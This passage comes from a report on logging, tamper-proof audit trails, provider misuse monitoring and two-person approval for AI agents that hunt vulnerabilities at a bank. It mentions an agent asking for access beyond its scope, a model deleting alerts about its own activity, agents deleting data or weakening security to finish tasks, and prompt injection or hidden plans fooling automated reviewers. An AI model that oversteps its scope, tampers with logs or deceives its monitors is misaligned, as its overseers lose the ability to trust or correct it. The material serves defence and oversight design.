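| 4 | 10:20 | Analyst | Main | Token B | Sub-agent | Start, with token C for machine 4 only | Started | 3 |
| 5 | 10:24 | Analyst | Sub-agent | Token C | Test machine 4 | Run login test | App crashed | 4 |
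| 6 | 10:26 | Analyst | Sub-agent | Ticket 81 | Main agent | Send crash report | Delivered | 5 |
| 7 | 10:30 | Analyst | Main | Ticket 81 | Authorisation server | Request token for live payment server | Refused | 6 |
| 8 | 10:41 | Analyst | Main | Ticket 81 | Findings store | Create finding 12 | Saved | 6 |
| 9 | 11:00 | Analyst | Main | Time limit | Test machine 4 | End run | Shut down | 1 |
| 10 | 14:05 | Reviewer | None | Reviewer role | Finding 12 | Open | Displayed | 8 |

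Records 1 to 9 also give the model version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, and all ten give the scope, version 2 of the written test plan for the payments app. The "person" is whoever the agent was working for, so the analyst's name in record 7 does not mean she asked for the live server herself.

An investigator can trace finding 12 to its origin by following the last column backwards from record 8 to the crash report, then to the test, the sub-agent, the login file and finally the analyst's instruction. If a criminal later obtains the finding, record 10 shows that the reviewer opened it that afternoon.

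The log also shows that the agent asked to go beyond its scope and that the server refused. Record 7 has the crash report as its parent, so the request for the live server arose from the crash, not the original plan. The investigator may want to discuss this with the analyst and perhaps look at the agent's reasoning. The records do not show what the agent intended or whether the analyst told it to try. To find out whether she did, the investigator needs her prompts, including any she typed after 10:00.

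The log may also omit someone who saw the crash report. If the agent displayed the report in the analyst's session, she knew about the flaw at 10:26, but no record shows it. That display would be a disclosure under the definition and should have had its own entry. The test in record 5 might also have contacted another computer, which only a kernel or network record would show.

Leaving one field out of a log can make it impossible to tell whether an agent followed a rule. Suppose the bank's rule is that agents may run code only under a current token. Without the authorisation column, the bank could not tell from record 5 whether the sub-agent followed the rule. Nian and colleagues show that logging more events does not help if every relevant record lacks a field that the rule depends on. The bank should write its rules first, then check that the records contain the fields needed to test each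 one.

Without Record 9, an investigator could not tell whether the agent had finished at 10:41 or the logging had failed. Start and end records also help show whether an approval step missing from the log never happened or happened but was not logged.

### How the fields compare with OpenTelemetry

Few organisations will want to invent their own log format. OpenTelemetry, an open project, sets common names for the data that programs produce about their own operation, including a set for generative AI. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved this set to a separate repository in June and that it was still unfinished on 21 August, with "Development" status and no official release.

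OpenTelemetry stores each operation as a span, a record with a start, an end and usually a link to the operation that caused it. The names in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* cover about half of the example's fields well:

| Field in the example | Closest OpenTelemetry field | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Person | None in the AI set | The person the agent works for |
| Agent | `gen_ai.agent.id`, `gen_ai.agent.version` | Nothing important |
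| Model version | `gen_ai.response.model` | Nothing, if the provider gives an exact version |
| Scope | None | The whole field |
| Authorisation | None | The token, ticket or role |
| Target | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | A separate field, since the target is somewhere in the arguments |
| Action | `gen_ai.operation.name`, `gen_ai.tool.name` | Actions by people, such as opening a finding |
| Result | `gen_ai.tool.call.result`, `error.type` | A standard way to mark a refusal |
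| Parent action | The link to the parent span | Links that continue after the run, such as record 10 |

The set covers the model well, with separate fields for the model that the software requested and the model that answered, which may differ if a provider redirects the request. It covers permission poorly, probably because developers mostly use this data to find faults and control costs. The bank can add its own fields for person, scope and authorisation, but another company's tools will not recognise them.

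Some of the most useful log fields are optional. In OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, recording the text of prompts and answers is "opt-in", with a warning that the text probably contains sensitive information. This default is sensible for a customer-service chatbot, but the bank would have to turn on recording to know what its analyst asked for. The sample tool call in OpenTelemetry's *LLM call examples* records that the model called a weather tool but omits the city and the result. A similar record from a vulnerability hunt would show that the agent ran a test, but not on which machine.

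The bank should also check its sampling settings. Monitoring systems often keep only a fraction of their spans to save money, and OpenTelemetry lists the fields that software can use to select them. A random 10% sample is fine for measuring how long tool calls take, but it would have only a one in ten chance of keeping the record of the refused request for the live server.

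## Keeping the logs: tampering, retention and privacy

The ten records from the analyst's hunt are unreliable if her agent could have edited them. A model that can take over a company network can probably also take over the computer that stores its logs. It may tamper with them without any plan to deceive, for example by deleting an alert because the alert blocks its task. OpenAI's February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex describes an evaluation in which the model removed alerts about its own activity.

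### Putting the records out of reach

Separate custody means that whoever runs the agent does not control its records. At the bank, test machine 4 should send each record immediately to a log server that another team manages. The machine's credential should let it add records there, but not read, change or delete them. The code server and the authorisation server should send their own records directly to the log server, so that evidence of a refused request never passes through the agent's machine.

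The log server should use append-only storage, which accepts new entries and rejects changes to old ones. Many cloud storage services offer a lock that blocks deletion until a chosen date, and under the strictest settings even the customer's administrators cannot shorten the lock period. If the bank allows early deletion, two people should have to approve it.

An agent that controls test machine 4 can still stop it from sending records or make it send false ones. The log server should therefore raise an alarm if a running machine stops sending records, and should itself add the time and the sender's identity to each record. A firewall outside the machine provides a second record of its network traffic. If the bank uses an AI monitor to read the logs, it should expect some entries to contain text that could redirect the monitor.

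### A chain of hashes

Separate custody moves the problem to the log server's administrators, who could alter a record themselves. Hashes make such changes detectable. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the new entry, $h_{i-1}$ is the previous hash, the two bars mean "join end to end", and $H$ is the hash function.

A toy version shows how it works. Let each entry be a single digit, and let $H$ be the remainder after division by 97. The chain starts from 12, and the first entry is 4, so the first sum is 124 divided by 97, which leaves 27. The table continues with records 5 to 8 of the analyst's hunt, then shows what happens if someone changes record 7 from "refused" (2) to "issued" (5):

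| Record | Entry | Previous hash and entry | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, test crashes the app | 4 | 124 | 27 | 27 |
| 6, sub-agent sends crash report | 7 | 277 | 83 | 83 |
| 7, server refuses a token | 2 | 832 | 56 | 59 |
| 8, agent saves finding 12 | 9 | 569 | 84 | 17 |

Changing record 7 also changes the hash of record 8, even though record 8 itself is the same. If the forger leaves the old hashes in place, an auditor who recomputes the hashes will find a mismatch at record 7.

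A forger who controls the whole log can recalculate every later hash and produce a consistent chain that ends in 17. The auditor can detect this only with a copy of the original final hash, 84, kept where the forger could not reach it. The bank might send the latest hash and the record count to an outside auditor every hour. The auditor needs the record count because a chain with its last 50 records cut off is still valid.

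Because there are only 97 possible results, a forger could easily find a different entry with the same hash. SHA-256, a common real hash function, has 2^256 possible results, and nobody has published a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

### Checking one record in a million

To check an early record against a chain's final hash, an auditor needs every later entry. That could mean a million calculations, and the bank would have to show the auditor all of those entries. A Merkle tree avoids both problems by combining hashes in pairs.

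The bank first hashes each of the same four records, which gives *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. It then hashes *a* and *b* together to get *ab*, and *c* and *d* together to get *cd*. Finally, it hashes *ab* and *cd* together to get the root, which it sends to the outside auditor.

If the auditor later wants to check record 7, the bank supplies that record and two hashes, *d* and *ab*, but not the other three records. The auditor hashes the record to get *c*, combines it with *d* to get *cd*, and combines *ab* with that to get the root. If the result matches the saved root, record 7 was in the log in exactly this form when the bank sent the root.

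Each extra hash in a record's proof doubles the number of records the tree can hold. Two hashes are enough for four records, three for eight, and 20 for just over a million. With SHA-256, 20 hashes take up 640 bytes.

Neither method proves that the log was complete or truthful when the bank wrote it. If the agent's software never recorded a tool call, no hash check will fail. If it recorded "read one file" when the agent copied 40, the chain will preserve the false entry. The best check is to compare the log with records from systems that the agent does not control. If the provider billed the bank for 412 model requests and the bank's log contains 398, someone should investigate the 14 missing requests.

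### Deleting secrets from a log that nobody can edit

Append-only storage conflicts with privacy because a bank may have to delete a prompt that contains a customer's details or an exploit. As with bulky test output, the bank can encrypt the prompt, store it elsewhere and put only its hash in the log. Deleting the prompt then doesn't break the log's hash chain, which includes the prompt's hash but not its text. If a copy of the prompt turns up later, the bank can use the hash to check whether it is genuine.

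Someone could work out a short prompt from its hash by hashing likely guesses and looking for a match. The bank can prevent this by adding a long random number to each prompt before hashing it, then deleting the number along with the prompt.

This also lets the bank set two retention periods. It can delete prompts and test output after a few weeks and keep the small records of who did what for a year or more. The longer period should depend on how long the bank might take to discover misuse. If logs are kept for only 30 days, an investigator who starts 35 days after the misuse will find no record of it.

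### Why providers want to keep prompts

The provider has its own reasons to keep the analyst's prompts, since some misuse is visible only across several requests. Under zero data retention, the provider keeps no prompts or responses after processing, so its safety systems can check only one request at a time. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, each of which may look unremarkable, in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes a similar concern at OpenAI about requests that look like ordinary research until someone reads them together.

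Real attacks also spread across sessions. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation from Anthropic's September threat report that targeted about 50 organisations. An agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Monitoring over time can also protect the customer, since a thief using a bank's credentials may be detectable only by comparing their activity with the bank's usual traffic.

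Stored prompts are a risk for customers because the provider may still hold the source code and exploits from a vulnerability hunt while the flaws are unpatched. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, regulated companies must also notify their own customers and update contracts when they add a vendor that holds their data, and some rules tightly limit who may read legal or financial material.

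### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs from its Mythos-class models for 30 days on every platform that offers them. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 and the corresponding versions of Fable, and describes the 30 days as a minimum. A bank can turn on retention in one workspace of the developer console and keep zero retention in the others, where the listed models are unavailable.

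Anthropic holds the data when the bank buys directly from it. Amazon holds the data for Amazon Bedrock customers, and Google does so for customers of its Agent Platform. Automated systems scan the stored conversations. By default no Anthropic employee can read them, but a small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled process, for example after it has been flagged. Anthropic records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Eligible customers can use their own encryption keys and get audit logs of access to their data.

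Anthropic may keep conversations for longer than 30 days if they are flagged or the law requires it. Eligible organisations can temporarily use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications, but Anthropic still screens each request as it arrives. It may change or withdraw the zero-retention arrangement, including in response to misuse.

The rule is broader for vetted security users. Anthropic requires retention from everyone in the Cyber Verification Program, even on Opus and Sonnet models that are not on the list, and by default its staff must be able to review flags. But an organisation that already has a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos can use every model in the programme with zero retention for internal work. This suits a bank with strict privacy duties, but it prevents Anthropic from monitoring over time the users whose models refuse the least.

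### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic designed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) with more than 100 customers as a longer-term alternative. EFS stores prompts and responses in cloud storage that the customer controls, encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of that traffic across sessions and accounts for serious misuse and signs of stolen credentials. For customers of Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud company runs this monitoring instead.

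If the system finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team collects the case from its storage or through an API and can look up the conversations itself. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy once the data reaches the customer's storage, and that their staff cannot read it. The monitoring software has to read the content to work, so the customer's keys do not hide the content from it.

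Anthropic offers customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review as three separate options. A bank that turns on only customer storage should not tell its clients that nobody at Anthropic can read their data. Anthropic's announcement does not specify what signal, if any, its staff receive when a flag goes to the customer.

EFS entered public beta in late November, as *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) also reported. In early December it was not yet generally available, and support for Microsoft Foundry was still to come. The delay especially affects security teams on Amazon Bedrock, which does not support human review of flags, so for now only organisations with a retention exemption can use the Cyber Verification Program there.

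### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI announced its own system on 19 August, when Anthropic still required data retention for most users of its new models. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes the system, Private Safety Processing (PSP), which looks for patterns across related requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. OpenAI began rolling it out to API customers in phases on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the consultancy Convective. By late November, OpenAI's documentation listed PSP among its retention controls for approved customers.

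When a classifier flags a request, or a sampling rule selects one, the system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's own Amazon or Azure storage. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and a pointer to the record. If the customer has turned on its own encryption keys, OpenAI cannot decrypt the record with its key alone.

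Anthropic's system analyses a rolling window of traffic, while OpenAI's, as Convective describes it, stores only flagged and sampled requests. Selective storage keeps fewer secrets, but if the first steps of an attack looked harmless and were not sampled, anyone investigating the later steps will have no record of how it began.

OpenAI's staff receive an alert's category and severity but none of the content. The customer gets the full alert, investigates it, and may choose to share content with OpenAI to appeal a decision. Under a legal exception, OpenAI keeps images that appear to show child sexual abuse so that they can be reviewed manually.

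OpenAI has two other arrangements for customers approved for zero retention, and can impose either on particular customers and models after written notice. Under Private Retention, it stores encrypted content on its own infrastructure and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. Under Safety Retention, which is for investigating or preventing severe risks, it may keep flagged content and have people read it.

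| Arrangement | Who holds the content | Who holds the keys | What the provider's staff see | Who investigates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic or the cloud company | The company storing it, or eligible customers | Flagged conversations, through approved reviewers | Anthropic |
| EFS with all options on | Customer | Customer | No content | Customer |
| Zero retention with PSP | Customer | Customer | Alert category and severity | Customer, who may share content |
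| Private Retention with PSP | OpenAI | Customer, under the August plan | Alert category and severity | Customer, who may share content |
| Safety Retention | OpenAI | OpenAI's documentation does not specify | Flagged content | OpenAI |

None of these arrangements covers everything an agent sends. If the analyst's agent uses an outside tool through MCP, the tool's owner decides how long to keep the data it receives. Some OpenAI services, including the one for hosted agents, store their working data until the customer deletes it and cannot run with zero retention. The bank should check each service used in the hunt before relying on the zero-retention label.

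### Checking the provider's promise

A customer cannot see whether a provider deletes the customer's prompts. Vercel, which routes requests to different companies' models, introduced a label in November for providers whose deletion claims have passed an independent audit. As Lagonsin (2026) explains in *Vercel adds audited ZDR label for AI model providers*, a security firm must examine the provider's code and infrastructure, test how it handles live traffic and publish the findings. Baseten, Modal and Wafer had begun audits when the label launched.

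An audit covers the software running at the time, which the provider may update the next week. Remote attestation could help by letting a customer check a signed report of which software a server is running. Tetali, the head of OpenAI's private-infrastructure team, discusses this technique in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, but lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the remaining challenges.

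### Can a provider judge a case it cannot read?

Suppose OpenAI receives a high-severity alert in the "cyber" category from the bank's account. The analyst may be running an approved test, a thief may have her credentials, or her agent may have acted outside its scope. All three could produce the same category and severity.

The problem is worse for users with reduced safeguards, because their legitimate work looks like an attack. Suppose five of 1,000 approved red teams have had an account stolen, and an alert flags 90% of those five and 20% of the honest teams. It would flag about 4.5 teams with stolen accounts and 199 honest ones, so only about 2% of the flagged teams would have a stolen account. These figures are invented, but the share stays small whenever honest teams greatly outnumber compromised ones and often trigger the same alert.

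OpenAI can add what it knows about the account, such as its access tier and how heavily the bank uses it. A sudden jump in use at 3 a.m. might suggest a stolen key, but OpenAI could not tell from it whether the bank had permission to test a supplier's server.

OpenAI can judge much more if the bank shares the prompts and its written test plan, but the bank chooses what to share. OpenAI could use its index to ask for every stored record from the period and notice if one is missing. It could also ask each customer to send it a Merkle root of its stored records every day. The bank could then prove that it had not altered the records since sending the root, while keeping unrelated ones private.

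In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, considers the design workable but thinks verification is the hard part. He also notes that customers become responsible for producing evidence. A large bank with a security team can do this more easily than a firm of five testers. Even at the bank, alerts should not go only to the team whose work triggered them.

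If the bank refuses to share anything, OpenAI can suspend its access, though it would be acting on a risk it could not confirm. Moving the bank to Safety Retention would help only with later requests, and a guilty customer would know to stop once it received the written notice.

A category and a severity are therefore enough to start an investigation, and sometimes to justify a pause, but not to settle a dispute. Before granting reduced-safeguard access, providers could reasonably require customers to agree to show the relevant records within, say, 48 hours, either to the provider or to an independent reviewer both sides accept. A customer that refused to show the records would lose reduced-safeguard access until it produced them, but would keep the ordinary model.

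## Requiring two people to approve

The bank's logs can show who misused a tool, but often only after the damage is done. A two-person rule is meant to prevent misuse by requiring two authorised people to approve an action before it takes effect. If the analyst could choose a target and send out an exploit by herself, a criminal would only need to bribe her or steal her account. Under the rule, the criminal has to corrupt or impersonate two people, and a colleague has a chance to catch honest mistakes.

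### From nuclear weapons to system administrators

"We've had a two-man rule ever since we had nuclear weapons," says Dale Meyerrose, a retired US Air Force general, in Big Think's *Pity The Honest System Administrator*. Armed forces use the rule so that no one person can tamper with or launch a weapon. The US Navy also put its encryption keys under two-person control after John Walker, a warrant officer, sold keys to the Soviet Union. Schneier notes this precedent in *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*.

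The US National Security Agency (NSA) extended the rule to its system administrators in 2013. Edward Snowden, an administrator employed by a contractor, had copied more than a million classified documents and given many of them to journalists. That June the agency's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress that the NSA was working on a two-person rule, according to the transcript in the House Intelligence Committee's *House Select Intelligence Committee Holds Hearing*. He said the agency had about 1,000 system administrators, most of them contractors. Fox News soon reported that administrators had to work with a colleague when opening the most sensitive intelligence. The agency also began locking its server rooms so that only pairs could enter, a change it had to make at about 15,000 sites.

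Auditors from the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General visited four sites and found that the NSA had only partly introduced two-person access to data centres and machine rooms (*NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives*, 2016). Server racks were unlocked at three of the sites, so even if two people entered a room together, one could reach the equipment while the other was looking elsewhere.

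Requiring two people to approve is affordable when the rule covers a small amount of work. Toxen (2014), in *The NSA and Snowden*, calculated that adding a second administrator for each of the NSA's 1,000 administrators would increase the agency's payroll by about 1%. Schneier, in *Protecting Against Leakers*, warned that two-person control can double personnel costs. Both can be right, because the cost of the supervised job doubles while the cost of the whole organisation barely changes.

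### The NIST controls

NIST's catalogue covers the rule in AC-3(2), "dual authorization". Each organisation chooses which privileged commands or other actions need two approvals, and its systems must refuse to carry them out until two authorised people approve.

AC-5 covers separation of duties, which splits a process between people instead of putting two people on the same step. For example, NIST says that staff who manage access should not also manage the audit system. At the bank, an administrator who could both grant Daybreak access and edit the logs could give a friend access and erase the record. Separating those duties would prevent this without requiring a second person's approval.

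AU-9(5) applies dual authorization to audit records. As reproduced in Tenable's *Dual Authorization*, the control lets the organisation choose whether two people must approve moving records, deleting them, or both. Requiring approval for moves matters because someone could otherwise transfer the records to a server they control and delete them there alone.

### How a system collects two approvals

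Toxen describes an old design from secure operating systems in which one administrator queues a change, such as a new account. A second administrator, who cannot start changes, must approve it before it takes effect. Because the roles are separate, neither administrator can both request and approve changes.

Cloud companies now offer similar systems. Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, has a multi-party approval feature that can control access to a protected backup vault. It works roughly like this:

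1. An administrator creates an approval team, names its members and sets how many must agree, such as two out of five.
2. The administrator links the team to the vault.
3. Someone who needs the backups requests access, and the vault stays closed.
4. Team members receive a notice, sign in to a separate portal with their own accounts, and approve or reject the request.
5. If enough members approve, AWS grants the access. If too few respond in time, the request expires.

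Changes to an active team also need the team's approval. Otherwise a dishonest administrator could replace the approvers with friends and then make the request.

The AWS feature covers only certain AWS operations, so the bank would have to build its own version for vulnerability hunts. The bank's authorisation server could issue the agent's tokens only after two people have approved the written scope. Each approval should include a hash of the scope document, so that the approvals become invalid if someone later adds a server to the target list.

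Approvers should also confirm each decision with their physical security keys. Toxen reports that Snowden used other people's accounts and tricked at least one colleague into revealing a password, so a system that only checked for two different accounts would have let him approve his own requests.

### Four places to put the approvals

The bank could require two people to approve before it admits a user, starts a hunt, lets the agent take a risky action or releases a finding.

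Requiring two people to approve each user stops one administrator from quietly giving access to a friend. This takes little work, because each user needs approval only once and perhaps again at a yearly review. But like the provider's identity checks, it gives little information about what the person will do later.

Two people approve the scope before each hunt. The second person can ask why it includes a supplier's server, or why a test of the payments app needs the payroll code. A scope is short and written for people to read, and the bank's other systems can enforce most of it. The approvers cannot foresee everything an agent will try within the scope.

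Approving individual actions gets closest to what the agent does, and sounds the safest. The difficulty is the number of actions. Hugging Face's log of July's intrusion contained more than 17,000 events. If an approver spent 30 seconds on each one, that would take

$$17{,}000 \times 30 \text{ seconds} = 510{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 142 \text{ hours}$$

Two approvers would need 283 hours in total, or almost six days each without sleep, to review what the agents did over a weekend. An authorised hunt may be smaller, but 30 seconds is very little time to understand a command that tests an exploit.

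The bank could ask for approval only when the agent needs to leave its sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agents, of which 720 needed permission to leave the sandbox. At that rate, 17,000 actions would produce 1,224 requests, or about ten hours of work for each approver. A vulnerability hunt might produce more, because exploits often need unusual permissions.

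Findings are rarely released, and a release is hard to reverse because nobody can make the recipient forget a working exploit. The second approver can check the recipient and whether the report needs to include the exploit. Requiring a second approver does not restrict people inside the bank who have already read the finding.

The table compares the workloads for one large hunt. The reading times and the three releases are assumptions.

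| What two people approve | Number | Time for each | Total per approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new user | 1 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| The scope | 1 | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Every action | 17,000 | 30 seconds | 142 hours |
| Actions that leave the sandbox | 1,224 | 30 seconds | 10 hours |
| Release of a finding | 3 | 15 minutes | 45 minutes |

The bank can reasonably require two people to approve new users, scopes and releases. For individual actions, it should require this only for a short list of those that are both rare and dangerous, such as running an exploit against a live system or opening a route to the internet. The list is too long if it produces dozens of requests a day.

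### Approval fatigue

The workload figures apply only if people read what they approve. People who supervise coding agents also experience the consent fatigue that NIST warns of, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

The best evidence comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor gave coding work to 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Just 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, but about 5% did when it came after 50 or more requests.

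The testers worked in a made-up environment and faced few consequences for mistakes, so bank staff guarding their own systems may do better. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that its automatic reviewer outperforms people. But neither point easily explains why testers caught fewer commands in longer sessions.

Claude Code's users approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of the whole plans Claude shows them. The 97% approval rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue, since most requests are harmless and OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it sees. The comparison with plans is more useful. Some plan rejections are probably about taste more than danger, but people evidently engage with a plan. A hunt's scope is much more like a plan than a single command, which is another reason to require the two approvals for the scope.

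Tired users also find ways to avoid approval requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance, and most of those rules were broad enough to let almost any code run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had approved in advance every command beginning with "python". The bank should therefore prevent individual users from changing the approval rules. Otherwise, a strict policy may leave it with fewer checks than a moderate one.

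### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose each reviewer misses a bad request with probability *q*. If their errors are independent, both miss it with probability *q*². But two people often make the same mistake. The correlation *r* measures how far their errors go together, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if the reviewers always fail on the same requests. The chance that both miss a bad request is

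$$P(\text{both miss}) = q^2 + r\,q(1-q)$$

The first term is the chance of two independent misses. The second adds the misses that the reviewers share. If each reviewer misses 10% of bad requests, the results are:

| Correlation | Both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

A second reviewer catches nine-tenths of the first reviewer's misses if their errors are independent, but less than half, for the same salary, if their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

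At the bank, shared errors would probably come from shared information. If both approvers read an agent-written summary that omits a server, both will miss it. The second approver may also see the first one's signature and assume that somebody has checked the details. The bank can make shared errors less likely by hiding the first decision until the second person has decided. It can also have one approver compare the scope with the business need and the other look up who owns each address. Similarly, NIST counts two security filters as independent only if they use different code and supporting libraries.

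Adding a second reviewer helps little when both are inattentive. The testers in Anthropic's study missed about 95% of dangerous commands after 50 requests. Even if two such reviewers made independent errors, both would miss about 90% of dangerous commands.

The study can also test this arithmetic, because Anthropic ran its automatic reviewer on the same 1,053 commands. The automatic reviewer missed 116 of them, or 11.0%. The people caught only six of those 116, so the pair together would have missed 110, or 10.4%. The correlation between their errors works out at about 0.09, which means their mistakes overlapped little more than chance would predict. The human reviewers added so little because they missed 86% of the commands.

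The bank can test its approvers by occasionally putting a fake bad request in the queue. The results would show how often each person misses one and whether both miss the same ones. The systems must block these requests even if both people approve them.

Requiring a second reviewer also blocks more legitimate work. If each reviewer wrongly refuses 5% of legitimate requests and their errors are independent, at least one of them will refuse almost 10%. When they are reviewing a scope, a wrong refusal usually leads to a conversation and a corrected document, but if they had to review thousands of small actions, the refusals could stop the search for vulnerabilities.

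### Collusion

The formula covers honest errors, but not an analyst who persuades her approver to help or a manager who pressures a junior colleague to sign. NIST suggests rotating approval duties to reduce the risk of collusion.

Suppose 20 people at the bank can approve a scope and one of them is willing to help a dishonest analyst. If the analyst picks her own approver, she will succeed every time. If the system picks at random, she has a one-in-20 chance. But if she can withdraw a request and submit it again, ten attempts raise her chance to about 40%. So the system should keep the same approver when someone resubmits a request, and record every withdrawal.

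A randomly selected approver from another department may not understand the test. The bank could choose one approver from the analyst's own team for expertise and draw the other from trained staff elsewhere who report to a different manager.

Toxen's design for moving classified files uses encryption so that stealing a file requires collusion. The software encrypts each file with a colleague's public key, so the administrator who carries the file cannot open it. The bank could do the same when a finding moves between systems, so that an employee who copied the file on the way could not sell a readable version.

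### Emergencies and small teams

Waiting for a second person can be dangerous during a break-in. NIST tells organisations to weigh this risk where an immediate response is needed to protect the public or the environment. Its control AC-3(10), "audited override", lets people in named roles bypass an access control under conditions the organisation defined in advance.

A bank might let its on-call security officer start an emergency investigation at 3 a.m. without a second approval. The system should alert a second person at once, end the access after a few hours and require a review the next day. If the bank uses this override every week, it probably has too few approvers on duty.

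Stopping an agent should never need two approvals, because a mistaken stop usually loses only some work. OpenAI's new incident rules let staff who are paged about severe alerts end an experiment. The bank should let one person stop its agent but require two to approve restarting it.

Requiring two people to approve is harder for small teams. In a firm with two testers, each would approve the other's work every time, and both would soon know what the other lets through. The client can approve the scope, since the firm needs its permission anyway, and could also approve any release of the findings to someone else. A volunteer who maintains an open-source project alone may have nobody to ask. A delay could help, such as holding an exploit in the project's private storage for 24 hours and notifying every device the owner uses. This would give the owner time to notice a thief, but it would not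 restrain a dishonest owner.

### Can a model be the second party?

One reason to use a model as the second approver is that it does not get tired after 50 requests. OpenAI's auto-review is a clear example. Codex can work freely inside a sandbox but needs approval for actions outside it, such as editing a protected file or contacting a blocked website. Normally the user answers these requests. In auto-review mode, a separate agent answers them instead. It receives the planned action and the recent context, then considers what the user wanted, the security policy and the likely harm.

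If the reviewer approves, the action goes ahead. If it refuses, it gives a reason, and Codex must find a safer way or ask the user. Repeated refusals end the run. OpenAI's documentation calls the mode "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because it changes who answers the request but not the sandbox rules.

In the sample of 10,000 actions, auto-review refused seven of the 720 requests. Codex found a safer way in four of the seven cases and asked the user in the other three. At that rate, a hunt of 17,000 actions would produce about five questions, few enough for two people to consider each one carefully.

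Trębacz and colleagues also tested the reviewer on artificial dangerous cases. It refused 90.3% of actions in which an agent went too far in trying to finish its task, for example by deleting data or weakening security settings. It refused 99.3% of a set of actions caused by hidden malicious instructions. That figure fell to 90.2% when the researchers included destructive deletions and data tampering, though they considered many of the missed cases too minor to block.

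OpenAI's preliminary finding is that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the July runs it tested. This is encouraging because an attack with many steps gives a reviewer many chances to catch it, and one refusal that pauses the run may be enough. But OpenAI has not published how many runs it tested or which actions the reviewer missed. A flag in a replay also does not show what these persistent agents would have done next.

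A more basic limit of auto-review as a second party is that it checks the agent on the user's behalf and gives weight to the user's wishes, while a two-person rule has to check the user as well. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that the reviewer can approve high-risk actions if the user has given enough authorisation. This makes sense when the worry is an agent that exceeds its instructions, but it is much less useful against a dishonest analyst, who can instruct the agent to copy the exploit.

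Anthropic's auto mode goes a little further, with a category of actions that its reviewer should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the organisation. An organisation can add its own actions to this category. But a user can still run such an action by leaving auto mode or typing the command personally. The bank would have to remove both options before the model could restrain the bank's own staff.

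Someone can also deceive a model with text. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead auto-review into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating auto-review as a guarantee of security. They add that it doesn't protect against a model that deliberately hides its plans, since such a model could make a request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox. Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked Anthropic's reviewer with artificial cases for two weeks. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer in response, and its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

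The agent and the reviewer may also make the same mistakes if they are versions of the same model. For example, a misleading comment in the source code might lead both to treat a live server as a test machine. Using a reviewer from another provider would probably reduce these shared errors, but it would also send the bank's code to a second company.

The bank should use a model to review the thousands of small actions that people cannot read, and let the model refuse or pause them. The bank should not count the model as one of the two approvers for a scope or a release. Those decisions need someone who can phone the supplier, who answers to a different manager, and whom the bank can hold responsible. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

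### What the providers require

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's published rules require two people to approve each action, which is sensible given the workload. The rules also do not clearly require two approvals at the points where this would be practical.

OpenAI asks customers to name a reviewer for their first task, but its onboarding guide does not specify what the reviewer must approve or whether work must wait for that approval. In the guide, OpenAI also tells customers to keep people involved in decisions about high-impact findings and repairs, but it does not ask for two people to be involved.

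Anthropic requires in-house and government red teams to have each test authorised in advance, which is close to requiring approval of the scope. But the published wording does not require the authoriser to be a different person from the tester, and the head of a red team may have authority over the systems it tests. For outside services, the officer signs for the service as a whole, not for each client's test.

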